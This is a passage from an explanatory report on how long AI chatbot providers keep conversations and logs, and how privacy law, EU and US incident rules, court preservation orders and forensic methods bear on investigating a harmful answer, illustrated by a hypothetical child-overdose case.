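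Providers delete temporary chats much sooner. Google keeps them for 72 hours and OpenAI for up to 30 days, while AIChief gives a minimum of 30 days for Claude's incognito chats. In May 2026 Meta went further with Incognito Chat, which it says leaves no conversation on its servers. According to The Decoder, Meta processes these chats in a sealed server environment that it says it cannot look into, and the chat disappears from the user's device when the session ends. In August, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) still listed open questions about how outsiders could verify this. If the feature works as described, a screenshot is the only evidence a user can have of a harmful answer. MacRumors (2026) pointed out that lawsuits against OpenAI have relied on chat logs that the plaintiffs recovered.

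### Flagged chats and feedback

Companies keep some chats longer because software or a person has singled them out. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking the company's rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. OpenAI does not say how long it keeps chats that it retains for security reasons.

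These longer periods would rarely help with a wrong dose, which automated systems that look for abuse are unlikely to flag.

Rating an answer can also help preserve the conversation. When a Claude user clicks thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for five years. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, and the data it collects with feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats. When a user rates an answer from OpenAI, the company may use the whole conversation for training, even if the user has opted out of training, but *How your data is used to improve model performance* gives no retention period.

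Google also disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account. The record of a harmful answer might therefore survive for three years, but staff would have to search for it by the answer's wording instead of the user's name.

### Business accounts that store nothing

The phone maker in the medicine case would probably reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. By default, OpenAI keeps API monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after it answers a request. OpenAI still retains images that may show child sexual abuse, and intermediate results can stay on the machine with the graphics processor for up to 24 hours. Data sent to outside tools is subject to those tools'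 own policies.

Anthropic's pages are harder to reconcile. The late 2025 version of *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a retention period of 30 days for API prompts and outputs. The December 2026 version of *API and data retention* states that the company does not retain them by default, but also describes 30 days as the "standard" setting. A deployer would need to check its contract. Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years.

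In June 2026 Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for Claude Fable 5 and other models that it considers especially open to misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, so the company wanted to analyse a month of traffic together. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models.

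OpenAI sided with these customers in August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for misuse while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system. Until Anthropic's system is ready, some customers may use the models with zero retention, but only for internal business applications, according to its *Covered Models*. A consumer assistant would probably still fall under the 30-day rule.

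If such arrangements spread to consumer products, the deployer will hold the conversation and the provider will hold the model. An investigator would need both companies' cooperation to rerun the model on the same context.

| Product | Kind of chat | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ordinary | Until the user deletes it |
| | Deleted | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| | Temporary | Up to 30 days |
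| | Flagged, or sent with feedback | No period given |
| Claude | Ordinary | Until the user deletes it; training copy up to 5 years |
| | Deleted | Up to 30 days |
| | Incognito | At least 30 days |
| | Flagged | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years |
| | Sent with feedback | 5 years |
| Gemini | Ordinary | 18 months by default |
| | Temporary | 72 hours |
| | Reviewed by a person, or sent with feedback | Up to 3 years |
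| Meta AI | Ordinary | No fixed period |
| | Incognito | No copy on Meta's servers |
| Character.AI | Ordinary | No stated maximum |
| OpenAI API | Default | Up to 30 days for monitoring logs |
| | Zero retention | No copy, with exceptions |
| Claude API | Standard setting | 30 days |
| | Zero retention | No copy; flagged content up to 2 years |

### What the policies leave unsaid

These periods apply mainly to what the user and the assistant wrote. None of the policies gives a retention period for the model version, the sampling settings, the seed, the token probabilities or the identity of the server. Google's list of the data it collects, the most detailed of them, includes crash reports, performance metrics and interaction logs from the user's apps and devices, but no record of which model produced an answer.

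Companies may keep records of which server handled a request even if their privacy policies don't mention them, because those policies describe personal information and a server number is hardly personal until someone links it to an account. Anthropic reported in September 2025 what share of requests had gone to the wrong servers since early August, so it must have kept at least summary routing data for several weeks. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it could have looked up which server produced a particular answer.

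The policies are also vague about retrieved pages. Google saves the citations in an answer and some information from websites that people visit with Gemini. OpenAI says data from an app connected to ChatGPT stays with the conversation that used it until the user deletes the chat, but that rule doesn't mention pages from a web search. Anthropic leaves raw content from connected services such as Google Drive out of its training copies, unless the user pasted it into the chat. In the medicine case, the page about the weaker product could be missing from a conversation that looks complete.

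Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that Jennifer King and colleagues found long retention periods and a general lack of transparency in the privacy policies of six US developers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that outside investigators have no standard procedure for obtaining evidence from a provider.

### The EU's six-month rule for logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, monitor the product once it is on the market and supervise its use. Article 12 lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For other high-risk systems, a company could arguably comply without storing the full context or the seed.

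Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both articles cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices.

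Most consumer chatbots will remain outside the rule even then. The listed uses include hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and sorting emergency patients, and whether a product falls under one depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions and marketing. Google, for example, tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical advice. A general assistant does not become high-risk just because millions of people ask chatbots medical questions anyway. An app sold specifically to calculate children's doses could count as a medical device, and would then probably have to keep the logs.

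ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging in AI systems, could eventually settle what a log should contain. European standards bodies plan to use it to support Article 12. At the start of 2026 it was still a draft, which national standards bodies had been voting and commenting on. Such standards are voluntary, and a harmful answer would not trigger any duty under this one.

### When a company must report one harmful answer

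Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious harm to one person's health counts as a serious incident. Two nights in hospital would probably qualify, so a provider could have to report harm caused by a single answer, but only if the assistant were a high-risk system.

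The provider must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. Ordinary chatbots have no such restriction to protect the evidence, so engineers may correct the system prompt an hour after a complaint.

Separately, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, whatever product the model runs in. The EU's code of practice gives the details. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to reporting serious harm to health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still requires it to report serious incidents.

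The child's overdose is more likely to trigger the code than any other rule. One hospital stay could be enough, if the provider hears of it and sees a reasonable likelihood that its model contributed. But the parent would complain to the phone maker, which might never tell the provider.

Signatories also promise a root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the harm and the factors behind them, including the inputs. Ezell and colleagues criticised the third draft because the EU had not explained how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on. The final code specifies more of the content and requires companies to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but it does not require them to save every answer in advance. A provider that learns of the overdose after deleting the prompt would still have to do the analysis, but without the prompt.

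The US state laws have much higher thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include injuries resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A wrong dose for one child does not fall into any of these categories.

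New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Its definitions, as amended in 2026, largely follow California's, so it would not cover the overdose either.

California's SB 243 applies to companion chatbots and deals mainly with suicide and the protection of minors. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for handling suicidal thoughts. A single harmful answer does not trigger a report, and the yearly figures contain no individual conversations. People injured by a violation of the law can sue, but an answer that gives a wrong dose is unlikely to count as a violation.

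### The medicine case on day 45

Suppose the parent complains to the phone maker 45 days after the overdose. The timeline below shows when a record of the answer would disappear under each company's policy.

| Time after the answer | What disappears |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | Incognito chats with Meta AI; API requests under zero retention |
| Day 3 | Temporary Gemini chats |
| Day 30 | Temporary ChatGPT chats; OpenAI's API monitoring logs; API data under Anthropic's 30-day setting; possibly Claude incognito chats |
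| Day 45 | The parent complains |
| Month 6 | Logs under the AI Act's minimum period, if the assistant were high-risk |
| Month 18 | Ordinary Gemini chats, by default |
| Year 3 | Gemini chats that a person reviewed or that the user sent with feedback |
| Year 5 | Claude chats that the user sent with feedback |
| No fixed date | Saved ChatGPT and Claude chats; Character.AI chats; ordinary Meta AI chats |

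A parent who deleted an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude chat the day after the overdose would also be too late, because the company's copy would be gone by day 31.

The phone maker may still have the saved chat, but the provider's log probably held more. If the phone maker's software ran the web search itself, each request to the model contained the system prompt, the retrieved page and the question, and the log may have preserved all three. The log expired 15 days before the complaint, but if the parent had clicked thumbs down on the first morning, the phone maker could have asked the provider for it in time.

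Anthropic notes that website publishers may also keep their own logs of the pages its web tool fetches. If the publisher of the page about the weaker product keeps such logs, they could show that an assistant's software requested the page that evening, but probably not which user the request was for.

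## Privacy limits on keeping conversations and ways to work within them

In the medicine case, the provider's log expired 15 days before the parent complained. If the provider had kept every full record for a year, the log would still have existed. But at a billion answers a day, it would also have stored about 365 billion others. Privacy law limits that kind of storage, most strictly in Europe.

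### What the GDPR allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. Here the controller is probably the phone maker, with the model's provider handling the data on its behalf.

Article 5 sets out the principles that matter most for answer records. Under purpose limitation, a company may collect data only for stated purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Answering the parent's question is one purpose and investigating faults is another, so the phone maker should name both in its privacy notice. Data minimisation limits the data to what is necessary for each purpose. An investigator needs the whole assembled context, because any part of it could have caused the error, but doesn't need the parent's contact list unless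 the model received it. Under storage limitation, a company may keep data that identifies people only as long as the purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period, so each company must choose one and be able to defend it.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied these principles to a technical fault. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, had copied customers' data into a test database after a server failure and forgotten to delete it. A hacker later got into the copy and told the company. The court held that a company may reuse customer data to fix errors if this is compatible with the original purpose, but may not keep the copy longer than the tests and repairs take. By the same logic, a provider could save the parent's conversation to look for a fault but would need another reason to keep it afterwards.

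Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies to process health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The Court of Justice reads "health data" broadly, and in 2024 it held that the term covers an online order for pharmacy-only medicines, even if the customer needs no prescription and may be buying for someone else. A question that gives a child's age, weight and medicine almost certainly qualifies. Many companies rely on their "legitimate interests" to justify storing ordinary data, but Article 9 has no such exception.

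Article 17 lets people demand that a company erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it. The company may refuse if it needs the data to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. So the phone maker can keep the conversation if the parent threatens to sue. The company would find it much harder to justify refusing everyone's deletion requests on the grounds that someone might sue some day.

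The right of access in Article 15 also gives an injured user a way to get evidence. People can ask for a copy of their personal data, normally free of charge and within one month. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a dentist had to provide a first copy of a German patient's records for free, and that the patient did not have to give a reason. The patient suspected errors in the treatment and wanted the records for a claim against the dentist.

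The parent could use this right to ask for the chat, any memory entries and the logs tied to the account. It is less clear whether the right covers the retrieved page, the seed or the token probabilities, since none of them describes the parent. In another 2023 case, the court required companies to supply surrounding material when the personal data would be unintelligible without it, which might help the parent get the page. Companies can withhold trade secrets, and would probably claim that the system prompt is one. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. This change could make access requests less useful for preparing a lawsuit.

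If a parent asks for the log on day 20 and the company has a month to reply, the log may expire on day 30, before the reply is due. Under Article 18, a person who needs data for a legal claim can require the company to keep it after the company no longer needs it. A parent who requests both a copy of the log and its continued storage on the first day has the best chance of getting the full record.

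### The argument over keeping every conversation

A company might say that it needs every conversation because nobody can tell in advance which answer will hurt someone, and the harm may come to light months later. Investigators also need other users' answers to find out whether a failure is part of a pattern. The company often stores the chat anyway, so a full record mainly adds pages, settings and probabilities. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete logs for an initial period and keep them longer when an investigation requires it. They would also allow longer storage for riskier uses, such as financial decisions, even before anyone reports an incident.

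Under the GDPR, storage has to be necessary as well as useful. If one answer in a million is harmful, the company keeps 999,999 harmless ones for each record an investigator might want, and a regulator would ask whether a shorter period would do nearly as well. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and internet use for at least six months to help fight serious crime. One of its objections was that the directive covered people with no link to any crime. The directive imposed a legal duty to keep records and did not cover the content of messages, so the ruling applies here only by analogy.

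A large store of conversations can also be stolen, or demanded by people who have no interest in the original fault. An exact replay may require other users' requests from the same batch, so keeping one person's evidence can mean keeping strangers' conversations.

The possibility of an investigation probably justifies keeping full records of ordinary answers for a few weeks, if the company says so in advance and bars other uses. It is a weak reason for keeping them indefinitely. For health questions, keeping records for even a few weeks would probably require explicit consent.

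### Limits in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 does not limit how long companies can keep messages, but it bars companies that carry or store communications for the public from revealing their contents unless an exception applies, such as the consent of the sender or recipient. A civil subpoena is not an exception, so if the Act covers AI assistants, the parent's lawyer could not subpoena the provider for similar dosing conversations from other users. The Act lets the police require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a warrant or court order, but it gives injured users no such power.

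Congress wrote the Act with services such as email in mind, and it does not fit chatbots well. Unlike an email company, which only carries messages, a chatbot company is arguably also their recipient, and a recipient is free to disclose what it receives.

Other US rules limit retention more directly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its promises about deletion. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle government allegations that it kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and usually does not apply to a consumer assistant.

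California lets residents see and delete their data and bars companies from keeping it longer than is reasonably necessary. A company may refuse to delete data it needs to find and repair errors, so an investigator has a stronger case for keeping a conversation in California than under the GDPR. Washington State's My Health My Data Act gives people a stronger right to delete health data, with fewer exceptions.

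### The order to preserve deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their articles, and objected that OpenAI was still deleting chats. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked why it could not separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still had not committed to preserving them. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

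The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and API customers without zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Businesses on the Enterprise plan and universities on the Edu plan were exempt.

The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would delete their chats to hide it. In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) replied that nobody had produced any evidence for this, and that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, more than enough for a statistical sample. It argued that the order forced it to ignore its users' choices about deeply personal material and would take months of engineering work to carry out in full. OpenAI also said that it had told the Times about its deletion practices in February 2024 and had heard no objection for ten months.

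On 26 June District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. OpenAI was right that the theory lacked evidence, but nobody could have tested it once the chats were deleted. In August the court approved a plan to sample the chats marked for deletion, according to MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025). The sampling results are blacked out in the public court papers.

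The two sides then agreed to end the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to save new data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The agreement gives no reason for this exception, but it is probably European privacy law. The agreement also required OpenAI to preserve future chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

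OpenAI says it still holds some data from April to September 2025. Only a small legal and security team can see it, and only to meet legal obligations. If a parent outside Europe deleted a chat about a harmful answer in June 2025, the text might still exist. But OpenAI described the preserved data as text prompts and outputs, and an investigator would also want a record of the server, the seed and the retrieved page.

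### The 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read conversations that OpenAI had kept. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted 20 million. OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. In October 2025 the publishers demanded the whole sample, and in November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the 20 million de-identified conversations.

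In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that this went far beyond what the case needed. The publishers themselves estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million, involved their content. OpenAI offered to find these with search terms and text matching, and to study the rest through automatic labels that describe a chat's subject without revealing its words.

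OpenAI warned that its de-identification process removed names, contact details and identifying numbers but left medical and financial details in place. It cited a 2006 incident in which AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. OpenAI pointed out that the Times had itself cited private information when it resisted handing over its ChatExplorer logs, which record the newspaper's chats with OpenAI's models.

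Judge Wang considered all the chats relevant, because those without news content could support OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. To protect privacy, she relied on the smaller sample, de-identification and a protective order that limited who could see the data. Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes him as finding that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the documents. OpenAI's warning about de-identification is still sound, because a protective order limits who reads a private conversation but does not make it anonymous.

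In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that the first set of logs OpenAI delivered, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang called the data "unusable" and put the number of logs at 15.4 million, which means an average of more than 1,200 redactions per log. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026. The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the selected conversations because it had kept deleting chats while the preservation order was in force.

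In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, under a procedure to protect users' privacy, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these logs predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

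In their July motion, the publishers accuse OpenAI of hiding for two years that it could search its logs. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to tell the jury that the company deleted billions of others. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The lawsuits were still pending in November 2026.

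The dispute also showed that retrieving a single stored conversation can be hard. OpenAI compresses older chats and moves them offline, where only limited details such as the date remain searchable. In a sworn statement from August 2025, quoted in the July motion, OpenAI's witness Vincent Monaco said he knew of no earlier effort to retrieve individual conversations from the company's main offline storage. The publishers call his statements false. If he was right, a company can keep a conversation for years and still struggle to find it for an investigator.

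### Keeping the settings longer than the words

One compromise is to delete the conversation after 30 days and keep the configuration record for a year. If each record is 1 KB and the product gives a billion answers a day, a year's records would take up 365 TB and cost about $7,300 a month to store at the price assumed earlier.

These records are still personal data if they include an account number. The provider could replace that number with a random request number that also appears in the user's app, so the user can quote it in a complaint. Storing an ordinary hash of the question would be less safe, because anyone who obtained it could hash a list of common medical questions and look for a match.

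On day 45, the investigator of the overdose could still check whether other users had complained about answers from the same machine. But without the context, the investigator could not see which strength the model had received or measure how likely it was to answer "6". The investigator might find a server fault, but it would be almost impossible to tell whether the web page or chance had caused the answer.

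### Saving content only after a trigger

A company can also hold full records for 30 days, then keep only those that a trigger has marked as suspicious. The records must include the assembled context, captured when the assistant answers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun class this context among the shortest-lived evidence, so a system that starts recording only after a complaint would miss it.

An assistant has no signal as clear as an airbag firing, but it has weaker ones. A user may click thumbs down or mention a hospital in a later message. Software could also detect when someone repeats a question and gets a different number. In the medicine case, that check would have flagged the conversation the next morning, when the parent typed the same question and got the answer 2 millilitres instead of 6.

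Suppose a trigger catches 60 percent of harmful answers, and users report 30 percent of the rest within 30 days. Out of 1,000 harmful answers, the trigger saves 600 records, and user reports save 120 of the other 400. The company therefore keeps 720 records, or 72 percent, and loses 280. In general, the share kept is t + (1 − t) × r, where t is the share that the trigger catches and r is the share of the remainder that users report in time.

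| Caught by the trigger | Share of the rest reported within 30 days | Records kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 30% | 72% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 30% | 86% |

The second row may be more realistic than the third. A wrong dose in a calm, fluent answer is hard for both software and parents to spot, so the cases the trigger misses may also be the ones people report late or never. The surviving records would then over-represent obvious harm and distort an investigator's estimate of how often each cause occurs.

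False alarms limit the privacy benefit. If the trigger also fires on 1 percent of harmless answers, then at a billion answers a day, with one in a million harmful, it would save about 10 million records a day. About 600 of those, or one in 17,000, would concern a harmful answer. The company would still delete 99 percent of harmless records on schedule, and the saved records would take up 850 GB a day, compared with 85 TB if it kept them all. But the software has to scan everyone's conversations to find the suspicious ones, and under the GDPR that scanning needs its own legal basis.

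### Redaction

Redaction protects the people in a record by removing details about them, but some of those details may be evidence. A tool that removes the child's weight and every figure with a unit would delete the error itself. Even replacing a name with a placeholder changes the tokens, so a model rerun on the redacted text might give "6" a different probability. A tool set to remove anything that might be private can also make a whole collection useless, as OpenAI's 19 billion redactions showed.

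Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports while companies keep more complete ones for investigators. Redaction does the least damage when the company redacts only the copies it circulates more widely, but the complete record then needs some other protection.

### Encryption and deletion by destroying keys

A company can encrypt each record with its own key and give that key to the user or to an independent body. Someone who steals the database gets unreadable text, and the company cannot browse old conversations. The company still has to see the text while the model is answering, so users must trust the company not to keep a readable copy.

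If the user alone holds the key, a lost phone can destroy the evidence. Users could also refuse to unlock a record that hurts their case. An independent keyholder avoids both problems but has to be trustworthy and still available years later. Another option is to split the key into three parts, held by the user, the company and an independent body, so that any two parts can open the record. The parent could then get access with the independent body's help even if the company refused. Under any of these schemes, the company can no longer search the encrypted text for similar wrong doses, which is the easiest way for an investigator to find a pattern.

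Keys also make deletion more reliable. If a company destroys the only key to a conversation, every copy becomes unreadable, including those in backups. In the Tesla case, a hacker recovered a file that the car had marked for deletion. If Tesla had encrypted the file and destroyed the key, he probably could not have read it. A legal hold, the duty to stop deleting records that may matter in a dispute, must therefore cover keys as well as files. Each answer also needs its own key, because with one key per user, the company could not destroy the parent's other chats without losing the one about the medicine.

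### Copies held by the user

The company could instead give the evidence to the user and delete its own copy. A "save this answer" button might download the chat, the retrieved page, the settings and the request number to the user's phone. If the provider wants to keep the system prompt secret, it could encrypt that part so that only a court-appointed expert can open it.

Such a file would outlast every retention period discussed so far, and no stranger could obtain it through a copyright lawsuit against the provider. But few people would save an answer they had no reason to doubt. The parent learned of the error only after the child fell ill, so the button would have to keep working at least until a mistake became visible. Users could also edit the file without detection before showing it to anyone, unless the provider had digitally signed it.

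## Securing the evidence after a report and proving it genuine

By the time someone reports a harmful answer, some of the evidence is already gone, and more will disappear in the following days. Whoever saves the rest must be able to show later that nobody changed it.

### What disappears first

Computer crime investigators traditionally collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with the processor's memory and ending with archives. In August 2026 Dehghantanha and Homayoun proposed a similar nine-step order for AI systems. The table applies it to the medicine case, assuming the parent complains the morning after the overdose.

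| Order | Evidence | Likely state the next morning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chip, with the model's intermediate results | Overwritten |
| 2 | Assembled context | Gone unless someone logged it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Gone unless software was capturing them |
| 4 | Memory of the server and of the software that runs the assistant | Mostly overwritten |
| 5 | Serving logs | With the provider and the phone maker, often for 30 days |
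| 6 | Documents that the assistant searches | Available, but possibly changed |
| 7 | Saved tool calls and the assistant's memory | With the phone maker, if its software keeps them |
| 8 | Model weights (the numbers set in training) | With the provider |
| 9 | Training data and its history | With the provider |

The rule is to start with the most short-lived evidence still within reach. But how long evidence lasts can depend more on deletion schedules and other people's actions than on the technology. A log should last through its 30-day retention period, but the publisher of the page about the weaker product could correct it within an hour, so it makes sense to copy the page first, even though searchable documents come after logs in the list.

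### The first hours and days

The parent can start as soon as the child is safe:

1. Keep the bottle, the packaging and the measuring syringe, and write down when the assistant answered and when the child took the medicine.
2. Leave the chat as it is. Deleting it starts the company's deletion period, and editing the question or regenerating the answer confuses the history.
3. Record the screen while scrolling through the whole chat, then save every page the answer cites.
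4. Create a shared link and download the account data.
5. Click thumbs down, which makes some providers keep the conversation for years.
6. Write to the phone maker the same day, asking for a copy of all the data and for its continued storage.

The phone maker should first put a legal hold on the conversation, its logs and any encryption keys. Its engineers then export the assembled context, the tool calls and the memory entries, and copy the current settings and search data. They should correct the system prompt only after that. On the same day, the phone maker needs to give the provider the request number and the time of the answer, because the provider may not know that anything went wrong.

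The provider exempts its own log entry from deletion and looks up the server that handled the request. If that server is still running, engineers should take it out of service before anyone restarts it, because a restart clears its memory and may hide a fault. They then save the software and settings in use that evening, the list of recent changes, and the log entries for other requests on the same machine. Saving the weights is less urgent, and saving the training data is the least urgent, but the provider must not delete the weights if it retires the model.

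An outside investigator should ask both companies on the first day to preserve and disclose their records, and meanwhile save whatever is public, including the web page, the app's version number and the model name the service reports. Testing the live assistant early is also worthwhile, since the provider may update it without notice. If a company says it has no record, the investigator should ask which systems and identifiers it searched, because a search can miss records, as when Tesla overlooked crash data on its own servers.

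Everyone who handles the evidence must also keep a chain of custody, a record of who held it and what they did to it. Suppose an engineer exports the context at 10:15 and immediately writes down the file's hash. A lawyer receives the file at 14:00 and computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody changed the file in between, though the context could have been changed before the export.

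### Why the best evidence may be out of reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access to a system. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access includes logs, prompts, searchable documents and tool records, but not the inside of the model. Black-box access includes only inputs, outputs and timing. In the medicine case, the provider has white-box access, the phone maker grey-box and the parent black-box. In practice, investigators often have a mixture, such as logs without the system prompt.

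In the example of the fraudulent financial assistant, the provider traced the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The firm that deployed the assistant reached medium confidence from its logs. A regulator who saw only the outputs could not tell whether the harm came from the model or its inputs.

The evidence that best explains a failure is often the hardest for the people it harmed to get. Weights and training data last for years, but they usually stay with the developer. Short-lived evidence, such as the assembled context, survives only if a company arranged beforehand to log it. When a parent is given a single wrong dose, the context may well explain more than the training data, but the parent can't get either without a company's cooperation.

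The scheme is a proposal, and nobody has yet evaluated it on a collection of real investigations.

### Is the transcript real?

In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that people can easily forge screenshots and edit exported text without leaving a trace. Chatbot conversations have served as evidence in court, including in *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where plaintiffs alleged that a chatbot's outputs contributed to harm. According to Xing and colleagues, the authenticity of such records depends on seized devices, on the assumption that nobody altered the company's logs, or on later admissions.

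| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot or exported text | The wording the user claims to have seen | The user can alter it |
| Shared link | The wording on the company's server | The user can delete it, and the company controls the server |
| Provider's log | The wording and perhaps the hidden context | The company that may be at fault controls it |
| Answer signed by the provider | That the provider's key signed this answer to this request | It does not identify the weights or hidden prompts |
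| Notarised connection | That a particular server sent this text | Special software must be running when the text arrives |

A shared link is better evidence than a screenshot because the user can't type a different answer into it. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a link from a personal account shows the chat as it was when the user created or last updated the link. The link stops working if the user deletes the chat or the account. But if a lawyer has already opened it and continued the conversation, the separate copy ChatGPT created in the lawyer's account remains. Anyone with the link can read the chat, and OpenAI advises against sharing health information this way, so the parent should send it to as few people as possible.

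A genuine link can still mislead, because users can share a single response without the rest of the conversation. That would leave out any earlier message saying that the medicine was for an adult.

*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) explains that an ordinary encrypted connection between a phone and a server doesn't let the user prove to anyone else where an answer came from. Both ends share the same secret keys, so the user could fabricate a recording of the traffic. To solve this, *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) describes how a notary can take part in the connection and sign a record of it without being able to read the text. The user can then black out private details before showing the record to others. *VET Your Agent* (2025) applies the technique to AI agents that call a remote service.

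Hardly any parent would have notary software running when asking about a dose. In principle, the parent could notarise the saved chat the next day, which would prove what the company's server held on that later day.

Providers could make this easier by signing their answers. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature that ties each response to the request the customer sent. Other companies that handle the text on the way can add signed receipts for their changes. In the medicine case, such receipts could show whether the provider's model wrote "6 mL" or the phone maker's software changed the figure. Guan stresses that the signature does not prove that the answer is true, that there was no hidden prompt, or that particular weights produced it. A dishonest signer can also sign a false record.

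Some services already sign part of their output. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, Claude's reasoning comes with an encrypted field that lets the service check, when a customer sends the reasoning back, that Claude generated it. The check covers the reasoning, and outsiders can't run it themselves. Signed receipts can also expire quickly. NanoGPT, which sells access to AI models, found in tests that one supplier's receipts were gone within a day, so a customer has to save them immediately.

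Xing and colleagues propose that the user and the company both sign the state of the whole account, so that neither could rewrite a conversation alone. A deleted conversation would still leave a hash behind. In their prototype, the security data added only 0.9 percent to the size of a 21-kilobyte conversation. However, the company has to adopt the system before the harmful answer appears.

### Has anyone altered the log?

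A company can use a hash chain, in which each log entry includes the hash of the one before, to make changes to the log detectable. The table uses invented four-character hashes, though real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Event | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The search returns the page about the weaker product | None | 3f9a |
| 2 | The model answers "6 mL" | 3f9a | 81c4 |
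| 3 | The app displays the answer | 81c4 | d027 |

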